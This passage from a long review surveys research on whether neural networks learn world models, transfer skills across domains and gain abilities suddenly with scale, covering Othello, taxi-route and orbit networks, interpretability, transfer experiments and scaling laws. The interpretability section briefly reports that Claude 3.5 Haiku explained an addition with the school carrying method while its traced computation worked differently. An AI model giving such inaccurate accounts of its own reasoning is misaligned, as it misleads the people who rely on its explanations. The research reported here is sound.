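The editing experiment is stronger evidence. In 2,000 positions, Li and colleagues changed the activations so that the probe read one square differently, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the edited board. Half of these boards could never occur in a legal game. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors for possible boards and 0.06 for impossible ones. Without the edit, the same comparison gave about 2.6 errors. Stored games can't explain correct predictions for boards that no game could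 produce, so the network must have been using something close to a representation of the board.

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the work to seven language models. The models matched board positions with up to 99% accuracy and learned similar features.

The result depends on the training data, however. Li and colleagues also trained a version on championship games, of which there were far fewer, and 5% of its top choices were illegal moves. Vafa and colleagues found that when two openings led to the same board, this version usually failed to treat them alike. It also broke down as soon as they forced it to make unexpected moves, which hardly affected the version trained on random games.

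In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) report that when they retrained an Othello network to output the board, it often produced a wrong board that allowed the same legal moves as the true one. They also cite a study that describes an Othello model's computations as a "bag of heuristics". That description is compatible with the editing results, because a network could work out each square's colour by many separate rules of thumb and still use the resulting board to choose its move.

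### A street map of Manhattan

In 2024, Vafa and colleagues applied a similar test to taxi routes. They trained networks on sequences that gave an origin, a destination and a list of turns on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. One network was trained only on shortest routes and another on random routes. When the first network produced routes between new pairs of places, 97% were the shortest possible.

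A driver at an intersection has the same possible routes onward, whichever way they reached it. Vafa and colleagues tested whether the networks treated two routes to the same intersection alike, on a scale where the true map scores 1. They also introduced detours by replacing some of a network's turns with random legal ones.

| | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random routes |
|---|---|---|
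| Valid routes without detours | 99% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 1% of turns replaced | 69% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 10% of turns replaced | 8% | 100% |
| Valid routes, 75% of turns replaced | 0% | 74% |
| Same-place score | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The random-route network was larger and had about 40 times as much data. But a third network of the same size, trained on a large set of nearly shortest routes, did as badly as the first, so size doesn't explain the difference. Random routes include the wrong turns and recoveries that shortest routes leave out.

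Vafa and colleagues then drew the map that the random-route network's directions implied. The map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. They concluded that even this network was very far from recovering the real map.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the same kind of network from the inside and disagree. They could decode the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy at 99.6% of intersections. They also edited the network's encoded position to a different intersection, which should make it choose the next turn towards the destination from there. It did so more than half the time for 94% of the intersections they tested. They could also decode latitude and longitude almost perfectly, but they don't claim that the network uses these values, because they only read them and didn't edit them.

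They attribute the bad routes to errors in tracking the taxi's position on a good map. The network represents thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns of activity. When the taxi has made many moves and is still far from its destination, the signal for the current intersection weakens, and the pattern for another one can take over. The network then makes a turn that would be legal somewhere else. This situation is very rare in training but was much more common in Vafa's tests.

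If this explanation is right, strengthening the correct signal should repair the routes. Doing so cut the share of rides with an illegal turn from 8.5% to 2.7%, but raised success on the detour test only from 63% to 72%. Position errors therefore explain most of the illegal turns, but many detour failures remain.

The reply also fails for the network trained on shortest routes. Beckmann and colleagues could decode the position reliably at only 13% of its intersections. Both networks predicted accurately, but one had learned a usable map and the other a poor one. The theorem about world models in general agents doesn't apply to the network with the poor map, because that network can't reach its goals after a detour.

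### Predicting orbits without Newton

In 2025 Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network that predicts planetary orbits would learn Newton's law of gravitation. They trained one on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted positions with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then retrained it briefly to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which Newton's law says is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them.

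The force predictions were poor. A program that searches for formulas fitted a different law to each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When the researchers gave a simple learner the true positions, velocities and masses, the same search found Newton's law every time, so the task was feasible.

They also gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's positions at 450 times and the force on it at ten of those times, without saying that these values were forces. Most of the models' predictions of the force at the other times were poor, although their training text includes plenty of physics. The test covered only five solar systems, and all three models are now old.

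*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) explains the orbit network's results better than the idea that it had only a collection of shortcuts. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, with no indication that token 3,000 lies next to token 3,001, and it never learned an accurate map of space. Liu and colleagues gave their networks ordinary numbers instead, added noise during training, and varied how many past positions a network received.

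In the network given 100 past positions, the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse could be decoded almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998), and the force less accurately (about 0.9). In the network given only two positions, the force was the more decodable of the two (R² of 0.999). The first network seems to have learned Kepler's method of fitting an ellipse to the whole path, while the second seems to calculate forces, as Newton would. The ellipse-fitting network also made more accurate predictions.

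Training favors whatever predicts best, so it did not favor Newton's law when fitting an ellipse worked better. A network can have a coherent general procedure other than the one researchers were looking for. But Liu and colleagues used linear probes in a simplified setting, so their results don't establish that the networks use the information about forces or ellipses that they encode.

Researchers choose small worlds like these because they know the exact rules and can list every state of a board or street map. Commercial language models are far larger and train on text about many subjects, so a mechanism found in a taxi network may not exist in them. Part of the 2024 work tested larger models, including GPT-4, which solved every three-person seating puzzle but scored only 0.21 on a test of whether it treated equivalent sets of clues alike. Given the taxi reply, such a low score can't show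 that a model has no internal representation of the seating.

### Addition and rhyme in a commercial model

In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced individual calculations in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. As *Circuit Tracing* explains, they trained a "replacement model" to imitate parts of the original using components that are easier to interpret. They then traced the steps that led to an answer in the replacement. Because the original may work differently, each traced step is a hypothesis about it until an edit to the original confirms the step.

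Anthropic's summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, describes how the model adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the size of the sum, while another works out its last digit, which is 5 because 6 + 9 = 15. If the estimate is about 92, the answer is 95, the only number within five of 92 that ends in 5. When asked how it got the answer, the model describes the school method of carrying the one, so its explanation is evidently not a reliable report of its own computation.

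This method falls between the two hypotheses. It works for sums the model has never seen, as long as the estimate is close enough, but the last-digit path probably depends on learned facts about base 10. If GPT-4 added in a similar way, that would help explain why it did much worse in base 9, where 6 + 8 ends in 5 instead of 4.

In the rhyme experiment, Claude completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". A representation of "rabbit" was active before Claude began the second line, which ended with that word. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the line ended in "habit". When they inserted "green", the line ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. A system trained to produce one token at a time can therefore prepare for a word several tokens ahead. But this is a very short plan, and training on prediction alone may not have produced it, because Claude also had later training.

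### Switching off part of a model

Ablation is the network counterpart of lesion studies in people. Researchers remove some of a network's activity and measure how much worse it performs on different tasks. As with brain damage, worse performance on every task would point to a common mechanism.

Even skill at a single narrow task can have separable parts. In the taxi network, Beckmann and colleagues found a pattern of activity that encodes the direction of the destination, which they call a goal compass. When they removed it, the network still made legal turns, but its ability to reach distant places was severely reduced. In the one training run they followed, these two abilities also developed at a different time from accurate position-tracking.

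In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported something closer to a shared mechanism in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The paper borrows its main idea from global workspace theory, which holds that the brain makes a small part of its activity available to many specialised processes at once. To look for something similar in a language model, they measured how a small change in the model's activations affects its chance of producing each token, now or later, and averaged the results over 1,000 prompts. This gave them a pattern of activity for each token the model could be about to produce. They call the combinations of a few such patterns the J-space.

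They claim that these representations have five properties:

- The model can report them.
- It can bring them up or hold them when instructed.
- It reasons with them internally.
- Many different operations can use the same representation.
- They make up only a small part of the model's activity.

A model with its J-space suppressed could still write fluently, parse its input and make many automatic inferences, but it struggled with more complex internal reasoning.

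Process overlap theory would predict roughly this pattern, since it holds that many demanding tasks rely on a shared resource that simpler ones hardly need. But the pattern may arise only because any damage harms hard tasks first. Researchers can rule this out with a double dissociation, in which removing one set of activations harms reasoning but spares fluency, and removing another does the reverse. Even a clear double dissociation wouldn't establish a machine version of *g*, because *g* describes differences between test-takers.

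Gurnee and colleagues claim less than their title may suggest. They don't say that models reproduce the brain's workspace, which depends on loops of activity that these networks lack within a single pass. They take no position on whether models have experiences, and they call their method approximate, partly because it covers only concepts that fit in one token. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, comment on the work from the perspective of the brain theory. Their exchanges with one of the paper's authors led to some of the later experiments, so they acted as reviewers as well as outside critics.

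### Do different models end up alike?

Another test is to compare the internal representations of many models. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that these representations converge as models improve, even if one model learns from text and another from images. They suggested that the models are all approaching the statistical structure of the same world. They measured convergence by checking whether two models place the same items close together, as *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes.

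One such measure finds each item's ten nearest neighbours in each model and counts how many appear in both sets. With 1,000 items, about 1% of neighbours would match by chance if the models were unrelated. Other measures compare the whole arrangement of items, including the distances between them.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger et al., 2026) found that some of the apparent convergence came from how researchers calculated it. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and keep the highest score. Two 12-layer models allow 144 comparisons and two 48-layer models allow 2,304, so larger models have more chances of a high score. Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items to measure how much similarity chance alone would produce, then corrected for it.

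According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the trend in whole-arrangement measures largely disappeared after this correction, but larger models still agreed more on which items are neighbours, though not on how far apart those neighbours are. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that correcting the highest score over all layers can itself remove a real trend, so whether the whole arrangement converges remains open.

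Researchers also disagree about what the remaining similarity means. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but reports no consensus on what models converge to. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that untrained language models were more alike than trained ones (0.864 versus 0.612 on one measure) and attributes much of the similarity to shared design. A high similarity score is therefore poor evidence that two models have learned the same thing, although trained models could still converge as they improve. The paper also found that the similarity was concentrated in the layers that process input and was strongest on hard problems, where reasoning failed.

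Shared training text is another possible cause, as it was for the correlations between benchmark scores. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that three of four models reliably grouped concepts on the same topic, but only one reliably grouped synonyms that look different. Words on the same topic often appear together in text, so this pattern fits shared word statistics better than a shared understanding of meaning.

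The hypothesis would support realists about intelligence if models with different designs and training data converged on the same way of solving problems. Representing the same items as similar is a much weaker form of convergence.

### Fractured representations

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) doubt that better performance necessarily means better representations. They hypothesise that standard training tends to split one concept into disconnected pieces (fracture) and mix those pieces with unrelated ones (entanglement). Their evidence comes from small networks that each draw a single picture. Networks that people had bred over many generations, by choosing the images they liked, had more orderly internal parts than networks trained in the standard way to draw the same pictures.

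*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) points out that two representations can give the same results on normal data but different results after an intervention. Ordinary benchmarks would miss this difference.

The networks in the picture experiment are very different from language models, and the other evidence is indirect. The orbit network's five force laws look like fracture, and the taxi network's overlapping intersections caused the kind of interference that entanglement predicts. But the taxi network also responded correctly to edits of a single position signal, more consistently than it should have if its map were badly fractured. Both hypotheses could also be true, since models could agree on which items are similar while each stores its knowledge in pieces.

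Researchers could test this more directly in a large model by changing its representation of Paris so that a probe places the city in Japan, then asking about the currency, the language on street signs and the time difference from London. All three answers should change if the model uses a single shared representation, as Gurnee and colleagues' account suggests, whereas if the representation is fractured, some would change and others would still fit France.

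## Training experiments on whether skills transfer

Researchers can directly test whether improving one skill improves others by training a model on one domain, keeping everything else the same, and measuring its performance on unrelated domains. Finding a shared representation inside a model would not show that such transfer occurs. The common-capacity hypothesis predicts broad gains from the training, while the separate-abilities hypothesis predicts gains only near the trained domain.

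Training experiments measure how one model changes after one course of training, so differences in developers' budgets can't explain the result, as they could explain correlations between benchmark scores. Researchers can also copy a model exactly and train each copy differently, which allows a cleaner comparison than studies of far transfer in people. As in those studies, though, training may teach a task without improving any common ability.

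A simple way to report the result is a transfer ratio:

transfer ratio = gain on the untrained domain / gain on the trained domain

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, used reinforcement learning to train a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. Accuracy rose by 76.6 percentage points on these puzzles and by 3.4 on a collection of other puzzles. The ratio of the second gain to the first is about 0.04. The same training raised mathematics scores by 24.2 points, a ratio of 0.32. A negative ratio would mean that the untrained domain got worse.

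### One network for 604 tasks

DeepMind's Gato, a network with 1.2 billion parameters, was an early test of one network on many tasks. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) trained it to imitate specialist programs at video games, simulated robotics and navigation, and also trained it on text and images. Gato reached at least half the expert score on more than 450 of 604 control tasks.

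Gato shows that one network can hold many skills, but not that those skills help one another. On Atari games, they may even have competed for the network's capacity. Gato matched the average person on 23 games, while a network of the same size trained only on Atari did better than the average person on 44.

Reed and colleagues also ran a real transfer test, in which they withheld four tasks, trained smaller versions of Gato on different mixtures of data, and then gave each a limited number of demonstrations of a withheld task. For swinging up a pole on a cart and for a robot assembly task, training on everything worked best, followed by training on the same domain only. Training on text and images alone didn't help with the pole and made the assembly results worse. It did help with a game of collecting apples in a three-dimensional world, perhaps because the game's images look fairly realistic.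 For a boxing game, a network with no earlier training learned best.

Skills transferred, but transfer seemed to depend on how similar the tasks were. The test was also easy, because the full training data still included other tasks from the same domains as the withheld ones.

### Imitation against reinforcement

Transfer also depends on the training method. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce worked answers, while reinforcement learning rewards it for successful answers of its own.

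Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, compared the two on Llama-3.2-Vision-11B. In one task the model had to combine four playing cards into a sum that equals 24. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10, and in the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13. In the other task the model followed directions through a city. It trained with compass directions and had to use "left" and "right" in the test. These are the scores under the changed rules:

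| Task | Before | After reinforcement | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, in text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards, in pictures | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, in text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, in pictures | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

Chu and colleagues concluded that models trained by imitation memorise, while those trained by reinforcement learning generalise. But the collapse in navigation scores after imitation training may mostly reflect output format. A model that has learned to answer only in compass directions will score close to zero when the answer has to be "left", even if it can still work out the route. All four tests also changed a rule within the trained task, so they measure near transfer and provide little evidence about a common capacity.

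*Play to Generalize* (2025) tested transfer between less similar tasks, from simple video games to mathematics. Reinforcement learning on the games improved performance in mathematics, while imitation training on the game Snake lowered scores by 9.7% in mathematics and 12.7% in geometry. Different games helped with different branches of mathematics, which is more consistent with the games teaching several specific skills than a single general one.

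### Does training in mathematics help elsewhere?

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics alone. One copy imitated solutions by a larger model, and another used reinforcement learning on the same problems. The averages below come from their published scores. (They print 60.0 for one of them, but the four scores behind it average 51.0.)

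| Tests | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Other reasoning, without the planning test | 36.6 | 37.5 | 46.2 |
| Conversation, instructions and factual judgement | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

With reinforcement, the transfer ratio from mathematics to other reasoning appears to be 0.80. Most of that comes from one planning test, on which the original model scored 10.7% and every trained version scored between 65% and 69%. The jump hardly depended on the training method, which suggests that the original model was failing for a superficial reason, such as giving answers in the wrong format. Without that test, the ratio is 0.37 for reinforcement and 0.04 for imitation.

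Huan and colleagues use a similar index but divide each gain by the starting score, which gives the planning test even more weight. Ratios like these are unreliable when the gain on the trained domain is small. For example, one imitation model that barely improved at mathematics had an index of 741% on other reasoning.

The large loss on conversation and factual judgement is also hard to interpret. The imitation model scored 2.3% on HaluEval, which asks for yes-or-no judgements about whether text contains invented information. Guessing would score about 50%, so the model had probably stopped answering in the expected form. That failure would matter to a user, but the low score isn't evidence that the model had lost its ability to judge facts.

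In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a model's score on a mathematics test rose from 0.13 to 0.55 after imitation training and to 0.65 after reinforcement learning. The starting score was so low largely because the model ignored the required answer format, so only the last 0.10 of the 0.52 gain looks like transfer of reasoning.

Even after these corrections, reinforcement learning on mathematics seems to have helped with science questions and programming. This is some of the better evidence for a shared component in these models, which could be a general ability or a narrower skill, such as working through a problem in steps.

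### Transfer depends on the direction

If all reasoning depended on one capacity, training on any domain should help roughly equally in every domain. Yang and colleagues trained four copies of their model, one each on mathematics, science, logic and puzzles, and tested every copy on all four domains. The table gives the gains in percentage points.

| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
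|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Mathematics improved by about 20 points whatever the model trained on, while logic and puzzles mostly improved only with their own training. Yang and colleagues suggest that pretraining had already included a lot of mathematics, so almost any reinforcement could bring out the skill. The science results are less impressive than they look because the model scored below the 25% expected from guessing on GPQA, a test with four-option questions, both before training (around 10%) and after training on mathematics (below 20%).

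Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability for General Reasoning*, found that transfer was similarly uneven across six domains in small models. Training on tables raised scores on simulation problems by 14.6 points, but training on mathematics raised them by only 5.0. Mathematics was among the domains that helped others least. Training on a mixture of domains led to higher scores on every test than training on any single domain.

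*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on ordinary chat prompts, with a second model scoring the answers, improved a model's mathematics and programming nearly as much as training on mathematics did. Training on mathematics did not bring a similar improvement on open-ended tasks, because gains there required the second model's scores. Chat prompts teach very little mathematics, so the training must mainly have made the model use abilities it already had.

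### New abilities or more reliable ones

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this idea by giving models many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that it succeeds at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a model has a 2% chance of solving each of two problems, and training raises the first chance to 60% but lowers the second to zero. With one attempt per problem, the average score rises from 2% to 30%. With 256 attempts per problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained one would solve only the first.

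Yue and colleagues found that trained models did better than the original models with one attempt at a problem, but the original models overtook them as attempts increased. This held in mathematics, programming and visual problems, with models from 7 to 32 billion parameters. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter original model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this, because when the researchers read the original model's solutions to 25 hard problems that it rarely got right, they found at least one valid solution for 24 of them.

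They concluded that current reinforcement learning makes existing abilities more reliable without adding any, and may narrow the range of problems a model can solve. Imitating a stronger model did add abilities, which suggests that the slogan "imitation memorises" is too simple. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also cites work in which such imitation matched or beat reinforcement learning in relatively small models.

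Other papers have replied to Yue and colleagues. *REASONING GYM* (2025) describes a model whose score on a set of games rose from 0% to 3.3% after reinforcement learning, and interprets this as an entirely new ability. But a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will also usually score 0%, so the result contradicts Yue and colleagues only if the model before training keeps failing over a very large number of attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training with a curriculum can take a model beyond its original abilities. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would change their result.

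This dispute is partly about what counts as an "ability". A model that is right once in 256 attempts is useful only if something can recognise the right answer, and with enough attempts even random typing would solve every problem. But the dispute also affects how we test whether intelligence is one capacity or many. If reinforcement learning mostly makes stored skills more reliable, then a broad gain after training on mathematics shows that the same kind of training triggered many existing skills, not that a common ability grew.

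### When training makes other skills worse

Training a model on one subject can lower its performance on another, which is called negative transfer. In the four-domain experiment, when a model trained on science was then trained on mathematics, its science score fell by 12.9 points, back to about the level of guessing. Training on mathematics first and then science raised the science score by 2.5 points compared with science training alone.

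Losses like these could support Gopnik's claim that abilities trade off, but forgetting is a simpler explanation. When the researchers trained on mathematics, science and logic together, mathematics scores fell by only about 2 points. Science and logic scores both ended up higher than after training on each subject alone, which could not happen if those two abilities strictly traded off.

In *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026) trained a model on programming, mathematics, question answering and creative writing in turn. A short period of further mathematics training then raised its mathematics score from 57.66 to 66.04. Undoing a small part of the changes from the question-answering stage, with no further training, recovered 57.4% of the mathematics performance lost in that stage, which indicates that the model still had much of the skill.

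Mixed training can also worsen performance on individual problems. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compared two models on 30 competition problems, one trained on several domains and the other only on mathematics. The model trained on several domains did better on 16 problems and worse on 11. A difference this small could easily arise by chance, so it is weak evidence that the other domains helped.

At the other extreme, training can leave a model's other abilities almost unchanged. In *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training* (2026), training on medical text made a model much better at predicting new medical text, but its score on a broad knowledge test moved only from 49.2% to 49.5%, well within the margin of error. Training on Welsh helped no more on that test. The method penalized the model for drifting from its original outputs, so some of this stability was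 by design.

### Games and office work

Games suit transfer experiments because they share little content with school subjects. In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) trained the small model Qwen3.5-4B with reinforcement learning on 100 text-based games. The model then scored 63.48% on a separate collection of reasoning problems, more than copies trained on mathematics or programming. That collection includes a games category, so not all of the gain is far transfer. The ranking also depends on how good the mathematics and programming training was.

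Results have been less encouraging for agents that act in an environment over many steps. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, trained Llama-3.1-8B in one of four simulated settings and tested it in the other three. In early experiments, scores in the unseen settings fell as the score in the training setting rose. The realism of the training setting did not explain how well skills transferred. Training on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, prepared the model for a simulated science laboratory better than training in a simulated household did, although household tasks look far more like laboratory work. Adding irrelevant details to the training environment also helped, possibly because the model had to learn to pick out what mattered.

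Training on office work seems to transfer to similar work. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026) reports that the model GLM 4.6 improved from 25.37% to 36.76% on tasks in a simulated customer-support department. It also gained between 4.5 and 7.4 points on three outside tests of using software tools, which is 0.40 to 0.65 times its gain in the simulated department. Surge AI, the company behind the work, built the training environment and has an interest in showing that the training transfers. *Rufus-Air* (2026) found a gain of 7.8 points on one test of tool use and 9.8 points on another, which Surge AI had also used, while scores in mathematics, science and programming held steady or rose modestly. Both results are consistent with training improving a skill at using tools that is broader than one job but much narrower than general intelligence.

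### Adding code to pretraining

All these experiments start with a model already pretrained on a large amount of text. A few researchers have changed the pretraining data instead. *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* (2023) compared a 2.6-billion-parameter model trained on text and code with models of 2.6 and 13 billion parameters trained on text alone. The model trained on both did better on most reasoning tasks, including many unrelated to programming.

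Other results conflict. *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) describes work in which training on code helped models keep track of objects in a story, and an observational study that found no benefit on tasks inspired by cognitive psychology. Even a clear benefit might come from code being unusually orderly text rather than from programming skills transferring. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) proposes separating these explanations by writing the same training material in plain language and in code, then disrupting one property of the code at a time.

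### What developers' spending suggests

AI companies know more than outsiders about transfer in large models, and their purchases are indirect evidence of what they have found. Epoch AI treats their heavy spending on training environments for particular industries as evidence for its "contingent" world, but the strength of that evidence depends on the size of the transfer ratio.

Suppose training in an environment for one industry raises a model's score in that industry by 10 points and its scores in nine other industries by 3 points each, a transfer ratio of 0.3. Transfer then accounts for 27 of the 37 points gained. A company that wants to sell to law firms would still buy the legal environment, because it raises the legal score the most. The choice of environment would stop mattering to the company only if the ratio were close to 1.

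The spending is therefore decent evidence against nearly complete transfer, but we can't use it to tell a ratio of 0.3 from zero. Companies may also buy environments to teach models facts about an industry's forms and software, which a model couldn't learn through general ability alone.

### Withholding a whole domain

None of the experiments above shows what a large model can do in a domain it has never met. Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual, but outsiders can't tell what is unusual for a commercial model because they don't know what it saw in training. Researchers could solve this by training a large model from scratch with whole domains left out and publishing all the data:

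1. Choose a domain, such as chemistry, and remove every document about it. Outsiders can then search the published data for anything the filter missed.
2. Train several copies on the same remaining text, giving some of them extra training in an unrelated domain, such as law, and others the same amount of ordinary text.
3. Give every copy the same short chemistry course, with the necessary facts, and measure how quickly it learns to solve new problems.

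The third step is needed because a model that has never read about chemistry can't know the properties of an acid, however intelligent it is. If extra training in law made the copies learn chemistry faster, and the same happened with other unrelated pairs of domains, that would be strong evidence for a common capacity. If the copies learned chemistry at the same speed despite large gains in law, the separate-abilities hypothesis would be much more plausible.

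Filtering chemistry out of the training data would be the hardest part. Chemistry appears in recipes, crime novels and news about pollution, and removing all of these texts would also remove a lot of other knowledge. Leaving some of them in would make every copy look better at learning chemistry than it is, but the comparison between copies would still be fair as long as the extra law texts contained no chemistry.

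## Experiments on data, built-in structure and bodies

Training experiments can also test where general intelligence comes from. Defenders of built-in structure and of embodiment claim that their ingredient is necessary, but they often support this with evidence only that it helps. Even if built-in concepts let a network learn from a thousandth of the data, they aren't necessary if a network without them can reach the same ability, however much more training it needs.

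### Scaling laws

Researchers call a model's prediction error its loss. For each token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the model gave that token a probability of 90%, the loss is 0.11, and if it gave 50%, the loss is 0.69. Researchers average the loss over a large amount of text.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many transformers, the type of network behind current language models, and found that the loss follows a power law:

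L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

N is the number of parameters and N_c is a constant. The loss follows similar laws for the amount of data, with an exponent of 0.095, and for computation, with an exponent of 0.050, as long as nothing else limits the model. Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. But doubling the parameters reduces the loss by only about 5%. Halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many parameters, or about a million times as much computation.

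Kaplan and colleagues found that changing the ratio of a network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 had little effect on the loss. When they tested the models on other kinds of text, such as books and Wikipedia, the loss was higher than on text like the training data by a roughly constant amount, but the two losses fell together. The improvement on other text counts against an extreme stored-skill hypothesis, on which larger models would improve only on text like their training data.

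Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted a fuller formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

D is the number of training tokens, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants. The second term is the loss added by using too small a network, and the third is the loss added by too little training. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because no predictor could always guess the next word of a text.

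The formula changed how developers divided computation between model size and training data. Kaplan and colleagues' results implied that a developer with ten times as much computation should train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This used the same amount of computation as Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a large range of tests.

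Scaling laws therefore predict loss well. The prediction-at-scale hypothesis is about abilities, and the formula contains no term for those.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition and subtraction stayed near zero until the model had 13 billion parameters, then jumped. On MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, models of about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while those with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

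One of their examples is a good test of prediction at scale, because GPT-3's developers had suggested a different remedy for the model's failure. In the Word in Context test, a model judges whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one example, even at 175 billion parameters. Its developers suspected that the network's design or training task was the cause, and proposed a model that reads text in both directions. PaLM later scored above chance without that change, at 540 billion parameters.

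*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of the jumps come from the scoring. Suppose an answer has five digits, a model gets each one right independently with the same probability, and the tester gives credit only if all five are right.

| Chance that each digit is right | Average digits right | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
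| 20% | 1.0 | 0.03% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 3% |
| 80% | 4.0 | 33% |
| 95% | 4.75 | 77% |

The middle column rises steadily, but in the last column the ability seems to appear suddenly. The first model would probably score zero on a 100-question test. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by counting wrong digits, and the jumps became smooth curves. When they generated more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance on whole answers. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, more than 92% of the claimed jumps appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

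Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They reported that loss on six BIG-Bench tasks was already improving in models whose scores were still close to random. But they thought the lack of partial credit was at best an incomplete explanation for the jumps in scores, since jumps also occur on classification tasks.

Later work partly supports them. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) measured the probability that models assigned to the right option on MMLU and a second exam benchmark. This probability can improve gradually, but it still began to rise only after the loss fell below a threshold. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some cases but not all.

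Chance explains some of the disagreement. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained many copies of a network at each size on addition, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data between copies. At many sizes the copies fell into two groups, only one of which could handle longer sums. Someone who trains a single copy at each size may see performance jump or rise smoothly, depending on which copies happen to succeed.

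Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked inside such networks, using ten copies at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. In one task, the model was given a sequence of numbers that had begun to repeat and had to predict the next one. This required finding the earlier occurrence of the last number and copying the number that followed it. In each run that succeeded, the probability the model assigned to the right answer stayed very low and then jumped. The jump came at a different time in each copy, and earlier on average in larger models. Some small copies never learned the task, while all ten copies at each of 160 and 410 million parameters did.

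The jumps coincided with changes in attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens a transformer draws on. Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns of 16 components from just after a jump into the version of the network from just before it, and this produced most of the improvement. So average performance across networks can improve smoothly with size even if the ability appears abruptly in each one.

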